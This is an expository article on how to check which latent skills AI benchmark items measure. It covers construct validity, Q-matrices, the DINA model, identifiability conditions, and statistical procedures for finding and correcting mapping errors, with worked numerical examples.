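# Checking which skills AI benchmark items measure

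## Benchmark items, latent skills and the map between them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers usually report a single score for each model, the share of items it passed. Readers take that score as evidence about something broader, such as mathematical reasoning, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, or expertise that would help someone build a weapon.

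*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits this inference into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that construct validity becomes an issue whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that can't be measured directly.

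To conclude that a model "reasons well" because it "passed 70% of the items", a reader has to assume that passing each item takes reasoning, and that failing it shows a lack of reasoning and not of something else. These assumptions form a map from items to skills, which benchmark authors rarely write down. They name the set as a whole, and readers have to assume that the name describes each item.

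Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they measure, but only 53.4% offer any evidence of construct validity, even though the review accepted a mere suggestion that a benchmark's design captured users' intents better. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combines several abilities, so a single name for all the items is a poor guide to what any one of them requires. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. The original papers described their targets so loosely that the researchers had to group the descriptions under shared labels of their own.

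A plain average treats all items as equally good evidence about one ability. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption typically implausible. Two AI models that score 0.63 and 0.65 on a mathematics benchmark may have quite different strengths in algebra and geometry.

### Writing the map down

Educational testers faced this problem with schoolchildren long before it came up with AI. They use the term latent skills for abilities that they can't observe directly and instead infer from answers. Psychometric papers mostly call these skills attributes. Testers infer them from a response matrix, a table with a row for each test-taker, whether a pupil or an AI model, and a column for each item. Each cell holds 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

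The map is a second table, called the Q-matrix or, more plainly, the skill map. It has a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the item requires the skill and a 0 where it does not.

*Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis* (Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, 2000) shows how a tester fills in a row for the item 2½ + 4²⁄₄. A pupil can turn both numbers into improper fractions (5/2 and 18/4), find a common denominator (10/4 and 18/4), add them to get 28/4, and reduce that to 7. The skills are adding, multiplying and dividing integers, and converting mixed numbers into improper fractions. So the row has a 1 in those four columns and a 0 in any others.

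That row is correct only for pupils who work that way. Another pupil might add the whole numbers to get 6, see that a half and two quarters make 1, and arrive at 7 without converting anything. A skill map therefore describes an item together with a way of solving it. This matters for AI models because they may solve an item in a way its author never considered.

The Q-matrix grew out of work by Kikumi Tatsuoka, who in 1983 published rule space, a method for diagnosing pupils' misconceptions from their patterns of right and wrong answers. Barnes (2006), in *Evaluation of the q-matrix Method in Understanding Student Logic Proofs*, describes how the idea evolved into a table of items against concepts. Experts have usually filled in that table by hand. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, call the result subjective and warn that it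 can be wrong. The work is also slow, and Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, argue that building the table, rather than the statistics that follow, has kept skill-by-skill diagnosis out of most schools.

Mapping items to skills by hand is even more work for AI benchmarks, since many have thousands of items and new benchmarks keep appearing. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, doubt that hand-made maps can keep up. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), a framework for evaluating financial language models, still relies on a Q-matrix that experts defined. Arda and colleagues instead had a language model list the skills needed for each of 9,523 items from five benchmarks. It listed 2.9 skills per item on average. If those lists are roughly right, a benchmark that labels each item with only one skill omits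 about two others per item on average.

### From answers to skills

Two families of statistical models turn a response matrix into statements about test-takers. Item response theory (IRT) places each test-taker on one or more continuous ability scales and gives each item a difficulty. In the simplest version, which Desai and colleagues used on their benchmarks, the chance of passing depends only on the gap between the two:

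P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of passing is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 100% as ability increases beyond that point. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, name two general assumptions behind this family of models. One is that more ability never lowers the chance of passing. The other, local independence, is that a test-taker's answers to different items are unrelated once ability is accounted for.

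A cognitive diagnosis model uses the response matrix and a skill map to infer which skills each test-taker has. It outputs a list of skills present and absent, whereas IRT gives a position on a scale. The simple form of IRT above needs no skill map, so a good fit is only weak evidence of what the items require.

A benchmark whose items fit one scale well may still draw on several skills. Junker and Sijtsma (2000), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT*, describe a reasoning test for children where this happened. In the test, 417 children in the second to fourth grades saw sticks, disks or clay balls compared in pairs and had to deduce how an unseen pair would compare. Once tasks that no remaining child had passed were removed, the answers fitted a one-scale IRT model very well. But one could not tell from a child's total score whether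 the child could reason about weight in particular, or had failed because a third premise was too much to hold in memory. So Junker and Sijtsma wrote a Q-matrix for the nine tasks with six columns, three for the kind of comparison (length, size, weight) and three for levels of memory load.

The same paper gave the simplest cognitive diagnosis model its name, DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a test-taker needs every skill in the item's row; having most of them is no better than having none. The noise consists of two error rates for each item. Slip, s, is the chance of failing despite having all the required skills. Guess, g, is the chance of passing without them. The formula is:

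P(pass) = 1 − s, if the test-taker has every skill that the item requires

P(pass) = g, otherwise

Papers often write this as P(pass) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η), where η is 1 for a test-taker with all the required skills and 0 for anyone else. More general models let each skill, or each combination of skills, raise the chance of passing by its own amount. Liu and colleagues chose DINA for AI models on hard mathematics problems because a multi-step solution commonly needs all of its skills at once.

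The names "slip" and "guess" are a little misleading. Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slips and guesses may be the least important reasons for unexpected answers. Other possible reasons include a badly worded task, a faulty Q-matrix and a test-taker who solved the item in a different way. Mistakes in the map also affect the two rates, so the rates are useful for finding those mistakes.

### One item and three ways to map it wrongly

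Suppose a physics benchmark has an item with a graph of a car's speed, which is constant, and the test-taker has to find how far the car travels in ten seconds. The benchmark lists the item under "applies a formula", but answering it requires reading the speed off the graph as well as knowing that distance is speed times time. Let the slip probability be 0.1 and the guess probability 0.2, about the chance of picking the right answer at random from five options.

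| Knows the formula | Reads graphs | Chance of passing, going by the label | Actual chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Yes | No | 90% | 20% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| No | No | 20% | 20% |

Here the map leaves out a required skill, reading graphs. The error affects only AI models that know the formula but cannot read graphs. They pass 20% of the time, while the label implies 90%. If every model that knows the formula can also read graphs, the error does no harm and nobody will notice it. It starts to matter when someone tests a model that has only the first skill.

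Suppose all four combinations in the table are equally common. Models that know the formula then pass 55% of the time (the average of 90% and 20%), so an analyst who trusts the label will estimate the slip rate at 0.45 when it is really 0.1. Even an analyst who knows the true slip rate will misjudge individual models by trusting the label. Suppose a model fails the item, and the analyst started with even odds that it knows the formula and even odds that it can read graphs. Under the label, the chance that it knows the formula drops to 11%. Under the correct map, it drops only to 36%.

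Adding more items will not help if they share the fault. A model that knows the formula but can't read graphs would pass about two of ten items like this one, but the label implies that it would pass nine. Averaging over many items cancels out random slips but not an error common to all the items, so a longer test makes the analyst more confident of the wrong conclusion.

The opposite error is to list a skill that the item does not need. Suppose the map has a 1 for both the formula and graph reading, but the question's text also states the car's speed, so a model can answer without the graph. A model that knows only the formula then passes 90% of the time, where the map implies 20%. With the same even mix of models, those that lack at least one of the listed skills pass 43% of the time, so the guess rate appears to be 0.43 instead of 0.2. Models may get too much credit as a result, because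 a pass is wrongly taken as evidence of graph reading.

In *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, Rupp and Templin (2008) deliberately changed one entry in each row of a four-skill map. Deleting a required skill inflated the item's estimated slip rate, and adding an unneeded one inflated its estimated guess rate. Test-takers whose combination of skills no longer appeared in the map were often misclassified.

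If only one of the five options is in metres and the rest are in metres per second, a test-taker who notices this can pick the right answer without using any physics or reading the graph. If every model uses this shortcut and slips one time in ten, they all pass 90% of the time, and their results on the item give no information about either skill. The correct row for the item would have a 0 in both columns. Barnes shows a small Q-matrix with an item of this kind and comments that knowledge outside the table must be affecting the answer.

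The analysis is harder when only some models use the shortcut. Spotting the odd unit is then a separate skill with no column in the map, and a model can pass the item in two ways. A single DINA row cannot express "either this set of skills or that one". *Item Response Theory, Latent Classes and Rule Space* (Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka, 1987) describes the same problem in arithmetic classes, where a pupil with a wrong rule will sometimes get right answers on part of a test. A shortcut also raises the guess rate, just as listing an unneeded skill in the map does, so an analyst cannot tell from that rate alone which of the two is the cause. Telling them apart requires answers to other items, and even those are enough only under certain conditions.

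### The answer key, the skill map and the world outside

An item can also fail for reasons unrelated to its skill map. If the graph shows 8 metres per second and the answer key says 50 metres, the key is wrong, and models with both skills will lose the point for answering 80. Correcting the key fixes the item, and its row in the Q-matrix can stay as it is.

Whether the skill matters outside the test is a separate question. A benchmark might measure graph reading perfectly without predicting how an AI model would do in a laboratory. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Real-world relevance matters most when a developer uses scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

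Checking the skill map means assuming the answer key is correct and testing whether each item requires all the skills its label implies, and only those. Mistakes in the map can leave traces in the response matrix, such as the distorted slip and guess rates, but evaluators can find them only if someone has kept the matrix. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators routinely discard item-by-item answers once they have an average. The paper introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

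## What response data can settle in theory

An evaluator who kept every answer from an unlimited supply of test-takers would know exactly how common each pattern of passes and failures is. A five-item test has 32 such patterns. If two different skill maps lead to the same 32 frequencies, a larger sample or a better algorithm would not help the evaluator choose between them, and the evaluator would need another kind of evidence.

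A map yields these numbers only in combination with the slip and guess rates of each item and the share of test-takers who have each combination of skills. In the DINA model and its relatives:

P(pattern) = the sum, over all combinations of skills, of (share of test-takers with that combination) × (chance that such a test-taker produces the pattern)

Because of local independence, the last factor is just the product of the chances for the separate items.

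The map, error rates and shares are strictly identifiable if no other choice of the three gives every pattern the same probability. Generic identifiability is weaker. It allows exceptions, as long as they are so special that randomly drawn error rates and shares would practically never hit one. (In mathematical terms, the exceptions have measure zero.)

Gu and Xu illustrate the difference with four items, two that require only a first skill and two that require only a second. This test is identifiable unless the two skills are statistically independent, meaning that knowing whether a test-taker has one doesn't help predict whether they have the other. If the skills are independent, each pair of items has to be analyzed alone. A pair has four possible response patterns whose probabilities add up to one, so it provides three separate numbers. But there are five unknowns: two slip rates, two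 guess rates and the share of test-takers who have the skill. If the skills are related, the evaluator can use all four items together, which gives 15 numbers for 11 unknowns.

Such exceptions matter in practice because values close to them also cause problems. Gu and Xu drew 100 random sets of values for this test and simulated samples of up to 100,000 test-takers. The estimates approached the true values as the samples grew, but most slowly where the skills were almost independent. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022) proves a similar result for CatDINA, a variant of DINA. It shows that related skills can make up for having two items per skill instead of three.

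### Three conditions for the DINA model

Statisticians first tackled the easier case, in which the analyst already has the correct map and wants only the error rates and shares. In 2016 Xu and Zhang published a set of necessary conditions for this and a stricter set of sufficient ones. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, closed the gap between the two. In their 2018 paper on the Q-matrix, Gu and Xu then proved that the same conditions are necessary and sufficient for strict identifiability when the map is unknown as well:

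- Single-skill items: for every skill, the true map has an item that requires that skill and no other.
- Different columns: after setting aside one single-skill item per skill, no two skills have the same column in the rows that remain.
- Three items: at least three items require each skill.

Single-skill items are needed because of the "and" in DINA, which means that a test-taker who lacks any of an item's required skills does no better on it than one who lacks them all. Suppose a map has only the rows (1,0) and (1,1), so that one item requires the first skill and the other requires both. A test-taker with only the second skill then passes both items exactly as often as someone with neither skill, and the answers cannot separate these two groups.

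Without single-skill items, even the map of which skills each item requires can be in doubt. Gu and Xu built a 20-item test of three skills in which no item required the third skill alone. They then constructed two rival maps that gave the same probability, to within the computer's rounding error, to each of the roughly one million possible response patterns. They did this by setting the shares of certain skill combinations to zero.

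The three-item condition follows from the same counting as before. Three items that measure one skill produce eight possible response patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. These match the seven unknowns: three slip rates, three guess rates and the share of test-takers who have the skill. With two items, the evaluator is two numbers short, and only a relation to another skill can supply the missing information. If just one item requires a skill, even generic identifiability fails.

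These conditions set a minimum length for a test. For eight skills, the evaluator needs eight single-skill items plus some further items. Across the further items, each skill's column must have at least two 1s and differ from every other skill's column. Three further items allow only four such columns and four allow eleven, so the minimum is 12 items. Earlier, more general theorems would require 17. A test of two skills needs at least five items.

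The conditions also matter when the number of test-takers is finite, as it always is in practice. When they hold, the chance of picking a wrong map shrinks exponentially as the number of test-takers grows. Gu and Xu tested the conditions by simulating 100,000 test-takers on five-item tests of two skills and fitting 121 candidate maps to the answers. When the true map met all three conditions, it fitted best. When only one item required one of the skills, or when no item required one of the skills alone, some wrong maps fitted better than the true one.

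### Two skills, five items

The different-columns condition can fail even when the other two hold. In the map (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,1), (1,1), item 1 requires only the first skill, item 2 requires only the second, and the other three require both. Each skill has a single-skill item and four items in total, which satisfies the other two conditions. But without items 1 and 2, both columns are 1, 1, 1, so the different-columns condition fails.

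The three joint items separate test-takers who have both skills from everyone else, and they can do no more than that. To divide up everyone else, the evaluator has only items 1 and 2, which supply four equations. There are five unknowns: the guess rates of those two items and the shares of test-takers with neither skill, only the first, and only the second. As Gu and Xu point out, infinitely many solutions exist. Here are two of them, with every slip rate at 0.2:

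| | True values | Rival values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither skill | 10% | 10% |
| Only the first skill | 30% | 40% |
| Only the second skill | 40% | 30% |
| Both skills | 20% | 20% |
| Guess rate, item 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Guess rate, item 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Both columns of the table produce the same answers. In each, 34% of test-takers lack a skill but pass item 1, 40% lack a skill but pass item 2, and 11.6% lack a skill but pass both. More data would not help. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-item test of this type with 100,000 test-takers and still found different sets of values that fitted equally well.

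Here, the response data cannot determine the guess rates and the shares, but they may still determine the map. The theorem uses "identifiable" for the map, the error rates and the shares together, and Gu and Xu do not produce a rival map for this case. This is still a problem for evaluators who use inflated guess rates to find mapping errors, because they cannot tell a guess rate of 0.20 from one of 0.32 with this test.

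Adding one more item with the row (1,0) fixes the test, because the remaining columns become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0, which differ. Suppose the new item also has slip and guess rates of 0.2. Under the true values, 34% of all test-takers pass both items that require only the first skill. The rival values can match the new item's overall pass rate only if its guess rate is 0.05, and in that case 38.5% would pass both. The evaluator can compare these two figures with the share of test-takers who actually passed both.

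### When having some of the skills helps

Single-skill items are no longer necessary in the more general models, where someone with one of two required skills does somewhat better than someone with neither.

Gu and Xu prove that these models are generically identifiable if the test contains two separate sets of items, each with one item for every skill, and each skill appears at least once more among the remaining items. An item in either set must require the skill it stands for but may require others too. For strict identifiability with a known map, the sufficient conditions Xu published in 2017 included two single-skill items for every skill.

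The three-item condition is stricter in general models. If the map is unknown and fewer than three items require some skill, infinitely many alternatives fit equally well whatever the true values are, so even generic identifiability fails. Under DINA, two items can be enough if the skills are related. General models need more items because they have more unknowns. An item that requires two skills has four different pass rates instead of two. Three items that each require the same two skills give eight equations for sixteen unknowns.

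An analyst who already has the correct map sometimes needs only two items per skill, even in a general model, but finding or checking a map takes more items.

Choosing a general model does not always remove the need for single-skill items, because generic identifiability permits exceptions. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models*, discuss one for the map with rows (1,0) and (1,1). A general model can separate test-takers who have only the second skill from those with neither, provided that the second skill alone raises the chance of passing the second item. If it does not, as under DINA, the two groups are again indistinguishable.

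This exception would almost never occur if the values were random, but the difficulty of benchmark tasks isn't random. A model that lacks one required skill may well fail completely at a long proof or a program with several interlocking parts. For tasks like these the exception is common, so the evaluator needs single-skill items after all.

### Proposed maps and the names of skills

All these conditions apply to the true map, which the evaluator does not have. The evaluator can only check a proposed map. If the proposed map violates the conditions, response data could not confirm the whole model even if the map were right. If it meets them, the evaluator learns much less, because the true map may differ and still violate them.

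Suppose that all six items of a test require both of two skills, but the benchmark's designers believe that the repaired map from the example above, with its three single-skill items, is correct. Their map meets all three conditions, and it fits the answers perfectly if the analyst concludes that every test-taker has either both skills or neither. The estimate that no one has just one skill might make the analyst suspicious, but the estimate would be the same if the map were correct and the two skills always occurred together. The theorem excludes that case by assumption, since Gu and Xu require that every combination of skills occurs among the test-takers.

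Response data also can't show what a skill is. If an analyst swaps two columns of a map and relabels the shares to match, every probability stays the same, so the analyst can recover the columns only up to their order. The answers may show that items 3 and 7 draw on one skill and that item 9 draws on that skill plus another. To find out whether the shared skill is knowledge of chemistry or familiarity with an answer format, the analyst has to read the items or experiment with them.

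This matters for benchmarks because the dispute is usually over what to call the skill. Critics who say that a reasoning benchmark really measures recall may agree with its developers about which items belong together. If so, the two sides have the same columns with different names, and no response matrix can settle the argument.

The theorems also assume that the number of skills, and so the number of columns, is known. This is reasonable for a school test built around a syllabus, but less so for a collection of tasks that different people wrote for different purposes. The theorems keep the numbers of items and skills fixed while the number of test-takers grows, so a setting where the numbers of models, items and skills all grow needs separate results.

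### Skills that rise together

Eight skills have 256 possible combinations, and the theorem requires some test-takers with each combination. A set of AI models may not meet this condition. If developers improve many abilities at once, most models could have either very few of the skills or nearly all of them, and few or none might have, say, only the fourth skill.

The same thing happens in schools, where pupils learn some skills before others. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019) studies this case. One skill is a prerequisite for another if nobody has the second without the first. The paper's main example is the grammar section of an English proficiency test from the University of Michigan, which has 28 items and covers three skills. Templin and Hoffman analysed the answers of 2,922 examinees and found evidence that people learn these skills in a fixed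 order: rules about words, rules about links within a text, then rules about how words and phrases are formed. If that order holds, only four of the eight possible combinations of skills can occur.

When one skill is a prerequisite for another, some entries of the map are impossible to check. If nobody has skill 2 without skill 1, the same test-takers have the skills required by rows (0,1) and (1,1), so an item with either row gets the same answers. In the physics example, this happens if every model that knows the formula can also read graphs. No amount of data from those models can show whether the item also requires reading graphs, even if the analyst knows all the error rates and shares.

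Gu and Xu show that the data still determine the map, except for these interchangeable entries, if the map meets adapted versions of the three conditions and the analyst already knows of one single-skill item for each skill. For each item, the analyst can then work out the shortest and longest lists of skills that fit the answers. The two lists differ only in prerequisites.

This is enough as long as all future test-takers follow the same order. AI models may not, since a developer could train one on formulas but never on graphs. The result also depends on knowing some single-skill items in advance, and an evaluator who doubts the map has no obvious way to identify those items from the same answers.

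A fixed order reduces the number of items a test needs. If six skills form a single chain, eight items are enough to identify the order, the error rates and the shares, whereas six unconnected skills need ten. The first and last skills in the chain need two items each, and those in between need only one, because the neighbouring skills supply the missing information. This count leaves out the 1s that an item has only because of a prerequisite. The reduction assumes that the analyst has the correct map, so it does little to help check one.

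The problem is worse when every test-taker has either both of two skills or neither, and neither skill is meaningfully a prerequisite for the other. Gu and Xu exclude mutual prerequisites from their models because such prerequisites have no sensible interpretation in teaching, but a set of AI models could conceivably show this pattern. The rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) would then be equivalent, and the evaluator could treat the two skills as one without losing fit. Related skills help with identification only if some test-takers have one without the other.

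Evaluators can address this by looking for models with unusual combinations of skills. One model that knows the formula but cannot read graphs can be more useful for checking that item's row than many models that have both skills or neither. An evaluator who suspects a particular mapping error can work out which combination of skills would reveal it, then look for a model with that combination or train one.

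### Tasks that need many skills at once

Many published tests do not meet the single-skill condition. Gu and Xu's paper on partial identifiability gives the example of two forms of the TOEFL reading section, part of an English test for non-native speakers. Content experts mapped about 40 items on each form to four skills: word meaning, finding specific information, connecting information, and synthesising and organising it. No item on either form required only the last skill. In a mathematics test for eighth-graders from the international TIMSS study, only three of twelve skills had a single-skill item. A well-known fraction-subtraction test had single-skill items for two of its eight skills.

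Under DINA, skill combinations that make a test-taker equally capable on every item form a single group. The analyst can estimate the group's size but can't split it. To list the groups, the analyst starts with the combination that has no skills, then adds every distinct combination obtained by pooling the skills in one or more rows of the map. Each combination on the list represents one group.

For the TOEFL forms, this leaves 14 and 12 groups out of 16 possible combinations. The second form can distinguish people who can synthesise from those who can't only among people who can also connect information. The slip and guess rates remain identifiable for both forms, as they do for the TIMSS and fraction tests, if the experts' maps are right. Partial identifiability is therefore often good enough for a test whose map nobody disputes.

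If every task in a benchmark requires the same ten skills, its rows are identical, so merging them produces nothing new. The 1,024 possible combinations of skills collapse into two groups: those with all ten skills and those missing at least one. A model that lacks one skill has the same chance of passing each task as a model that lacks all ten.

The map also becomes untestable. If someone deleted nine of the ten columns, or added an eleventh skill to every row, the new map would fit any response matrix exactly as well as the old one. The evaluator could still estimate how many models are in the capable group and could find that the tasks have high internal consistency, but neither result would show whether the tasks require the ten listed skills.

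Real benchmarks are rarely this uniform, but those built from long, realistic tasks come close. An agent may have to find information, plan, write code, notice its own errors and report the result, all within one item scored as a pass or a fail. Such tasks are useful because they resemble the work evaluators care about more closely than quiz questions do, but a failure gives little information about which skill was missing.

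An evaluator could split a long task into stages and score each one separately. The early stages would require fewer skills, but the scores may violate local independence, which the theorems assume. If an agent can only reach stage three by completing stage two, its results on the two stages are connected for a reason other than its skills. The evaluator could avoid this by starting some attempts at stage three with the earlier work already done.

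Even then, a late stage may need several skills at once. To meet the conditions for DINA, the evaluator has to write short items that each isolate one skill and give them to the same models that attempt the long tasks. Ten skills require at least ten such items, and someone still has to establish that each item requires only its intended skill.

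## Procedures that find and correct mapping errors, tested in simulation

The theorems assume an unlimited supply of test-takers. In practice, an analyst has a few hundred or a few thousand, plus a draft map that experts drew up, and wants to know which entries to change. Psychometricians have published many procedures for this since 2008, nearly all for tests that humans take. In most of them, the analyst begins by fitting a cognitive diagnosis model with the draft map to estimate each test-taker's skills. The analyst then tries other rows for each item and looks for the one that best accounts for who passed.

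To compare the procedures, suppose an item requires two skills, A and B, but the draft map lists only A. Test-takers with both skills pass the item 80% of the time, and everyone else passes 20% of the time. All four combinations of the skills are equally common.

### Searching for the row with the widest gap

De La Torre (2008) objected that most checks of model fit assume the map is correct, so analysts cannot trace a poor fit to a wrong entry. The 2008 method, for the DINA model, examines one candidate row at a time. The analyst splits test-takers into those who have every skill in the row and those who lack at least one, then calculates how much more often the first group passes. This gap equals 1 − s − g, where s is the slip rate and g is the guess rate, so it shrinks when a row inflates either rate.

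Under the draft row, people with skill A pass 50% of the time, because only half of them also have B, and people without A pass 20% of the time, a gap of 0.30. Listing both skills widens the gap to 0.60. If the analyst then adds a third skill that the item doesn't need and that half of the test-takers have, the gap shrinks to 0.51, because some people who have both needed skills are now grouped with people who don't.

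With K skills there are 2^K − 1 possible rows, or 1,023 for ten skills. De la Torre also described a shorter search, which starts from the best single skill and keeps adding skills as long as each one widens the gap enough. In *An Iterative Method for Empirically-Based Q-Matrix Validation*, Terzi and de la Torre (2018) count at most 34 comparisons in this search for an item that requires three of ten skills. They also note that the full search tends to list too many skills. A skill that nearly everyone has barely changes the gap, so noise in the answers can be enough to add it to the row. The analyst can require a minimum gain before accepting another skill, but nobody knew what minimum to use, since it could vary with the sample, the test and the quality of the items.

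Terzi and de la Torre proposed computing the gap only for single skills and keeping every skill whose gap is at least about half of the largest. The analyst then refits the model with the new map and repeats the search. In one of their examples, the draft map had left out one of two required skills. The required skills had gaps of 0.40 and 0.29, and no other skill had a gap above 0.05, so the search restored the missing skill. They simulated tests of 15 or 30 items with 1,000 or 2,000 test-takers and 5% or 10% of the map's entries wrong. With the best cutoffs, the method got 92% of rows right on average.

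### Counting mismatches

Chia-Yi Chiu's 2013 refinement method does not use slip and guess rates. Under a given map, a test-taker should pass every item for which they have all the required skills and fail the rest. The analyst assigns each test-taker to the skill combination whose expected results are closest to their real ones. For each item, the analyst then adds up the squared differences between real and expected results, which is a count of mismatches when items are scored right or wrong. The analyst gives the item with the most mismatches whichever row of skills in the map produces the fewest, and repeats the process until the map stops changing.

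For 100 test-takers in the example, the draft row produces 35 mismatches and the correct row produces 20, all of which are slips or guesses.

Terzi and de la Torre argue that methods that estimate the error rates should be more powerful if the analyst knows the right model, particularly in large samples. In *Performance of the Q-Matrix Validation Methods in the DINA Model*, Kalkan and Toprak (2022) simulated Chiu's method and a version of de la Torre's search, and Chiu's did better. Both methods recovered more entries when there were more test-takers, and fewer when there were more skills or higher slip and guess rates.

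### The general discrimination index

The search for the widest gap only works for DINA. De la Torre and Chiu (2015), in *A General Method of Empirical Q-matrix Validation*, replaced the gap with a variance, which also works for models where having some of the skills helps. A candidate row with k skills sorts test-takers into 2^k groups, one for each combination of those skills. The general discrimination index measures how much the pass rate varies between the groups:

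index = the sum, over all groups, of (share of test-takers in the group) × (the group's pass rate − the average pass rate)²

In the example, the groups with the four combinations of skills A and B have pass rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.35. Three groups are 0.15 below the average and one is 0.45 above it, so the index is 0.25 × (3 × 0.15² + 0.45²) = 0.0675. If the row lists only skill A, the two equal-sized groups have pass rates of 0.2 and 0.5, and the index is 0.15² = 0.0225. Each skill alone explains a third of the variance.

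Adding a skill can never lower the index, because splitting a group in two can't reduce the variance between groups. The row that lists every skill in the map therefore always has the largest value. To keep unneeded skills out, the analyst divides each row's index by this maximum, which gives the proportion of variance the row accounts for. The analyst then picks the row with the fewest skills whose proportion exceeds a cutoff, originally set at 0.95. Neither skill alone comes close to the cutoff, so the analyst assigns both to the item.

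| Row tried | Gap in pass rates | Mismatches per 100 test-takers | Share of variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A only (the draft) | 0.30 | 35 | 33% |
| B only | 0.30 | 35 | 33% |
| A and B (correct) | 0.60 | 20 | 100% |
| A, B and an unneeded skill | 0.51 | 27.5 | 100% |

These figures assume that the analyst knows everyone's skills and that the skills are unrelated. If 90% of test-takers have either both skills or neither, and the rest are split evenly between having only A and only B, skill A alone explains 82% of the variance. If 98% have both or neither, skill A explains 96%, and the procedure will leave B out even with a cutoff of 0.95, although the item still requires both skills.

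The statistician Jingchen Liu suggested letting the cutoff rise with the number of test-takers, n, as 1 − 1/log n. De la Torre and Chiu (2016), in *On the Consistency of Q-Matrix Estimation*, replied that this rule would need about 500 million test-takers to reach 0.95, the best value in their own simulations. With a realistic 200 to 2,000 test-takers, it gives 0.81 to 0.87, which they worried might be too low.

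Later work came out closer to Liu's numbers. The simulations in *Reconsidering cutoff points in the general method of empirical Q-matrix validation*, published in 2019, showed that no single cutoff is acceptable for all tests. The paper's authors fitted a formula to their results:

cutoff = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = −0.405 + 2.867 × (item quality) + 0.000484 × (number of test-takers) − 0.003316 × (number of items)

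Item quality is the average difference in pass rates between test-takers with all of an item's required skills and those with none of them. For 30 items of quality 0.6 and 1,000 test-takers, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.85.

### Stepwise tests and the Hull method

Ma and de la Torre's 2020 stepwise method adds a significance test. The analyst starts with the single skill that explains the most variance and stops if it explains more than 95%. Otherwise, the analyst uses a Wald test on each remaining skill to check whether the model would fit significantly worse without it. Of the skills that pass, the analyst adds the one that explains the most variance to the item's row. The analyst then retests the earlier skills, drops any that are no longer necessary, and repeats these steps until the row explains 95% of the variance or no further skill passes.

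Nájera, Sorrel and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing fit and parsimony to improve Q-matrix validation*, wanted to eliminate the cutoff. Their Hull method, adapted from factor analysis, looks for the point after which adding skills explains little more variance. For each number of skills, the analyst takes the row that explains the most variance and plots the share it explains against the number of pass rates it needs (two for one skill, four for two, eight for three). The analyst discards any point that lies below a straight line between two others. For each remaining point, the analyst divides the slope of the line leading up to it by the slope of the line leading away, then chooses the row with the highest ratio.

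In the running example, skill A alone would be at one third, below the line from zero to the two-skill row, so the analyst rejects the one-skill option and enters both skills in the row.

Nájera and colleagues also applied the method to the answers of 2,012 British students in the PISA 2000 reading test. One item shows a graph of the depth of Lake Chad over several millennia and asks roughly what year the graph starts. The experts' map listed two skills for this item, locating information and handling a text full of numbers. Handling numbers alone explained 98.26% of the variance, and the best pair of skills explained 99.30%. The ratio for the single skill is (0.9826 / 2) / (0.0104 / 2), or about 94.5, against 4.8 for the best pair, so the method dropped locating information from the item's row.

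A software package by Qin and Guo (2025), *The Q-Matrix Validation Methods Framework*, implements the discrimination index, the stepwise method, the Hull method and a newer method that uses logistic regression.

### Treating entries as unknowns

Bayesian methods give each doubtful entry a probability. In Lawrence DeCarlo's version of the DINA model (2012), the analyst marks the entries that might be wrong, assigns each a prior probability of being 1, and estimates these entries together with the slip and guess rates and each respondent's skills.

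Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that the example item requires skill B. Ten test-takers have skill A but lack B, and two of them pass. Each had a 20% chance of passing if the item requires B and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Two passes and eight failures are therefore 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely if the item requires B, which raises the probability that it does to 99.98%. That confidence is justified only if the analyst is right about which skills the ten test-takers have.

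Chen (2013) tested this approach by simulation in *Examining Uncertainty and Misspecification of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnostic Models*. In one set of simulations, the analyst was unsure about all 15 entries in the column for one skill. Recovery was generally excellent when the rest of the map was right but broke down when other entries were wrong. Specifying three of the column's entries in advance helped considerably. In another set, 12 uncertain entries were scattered across the map, and recovery stayed generally excellent even with some wrong entries elsewhere. More informative priors did not reliably help.

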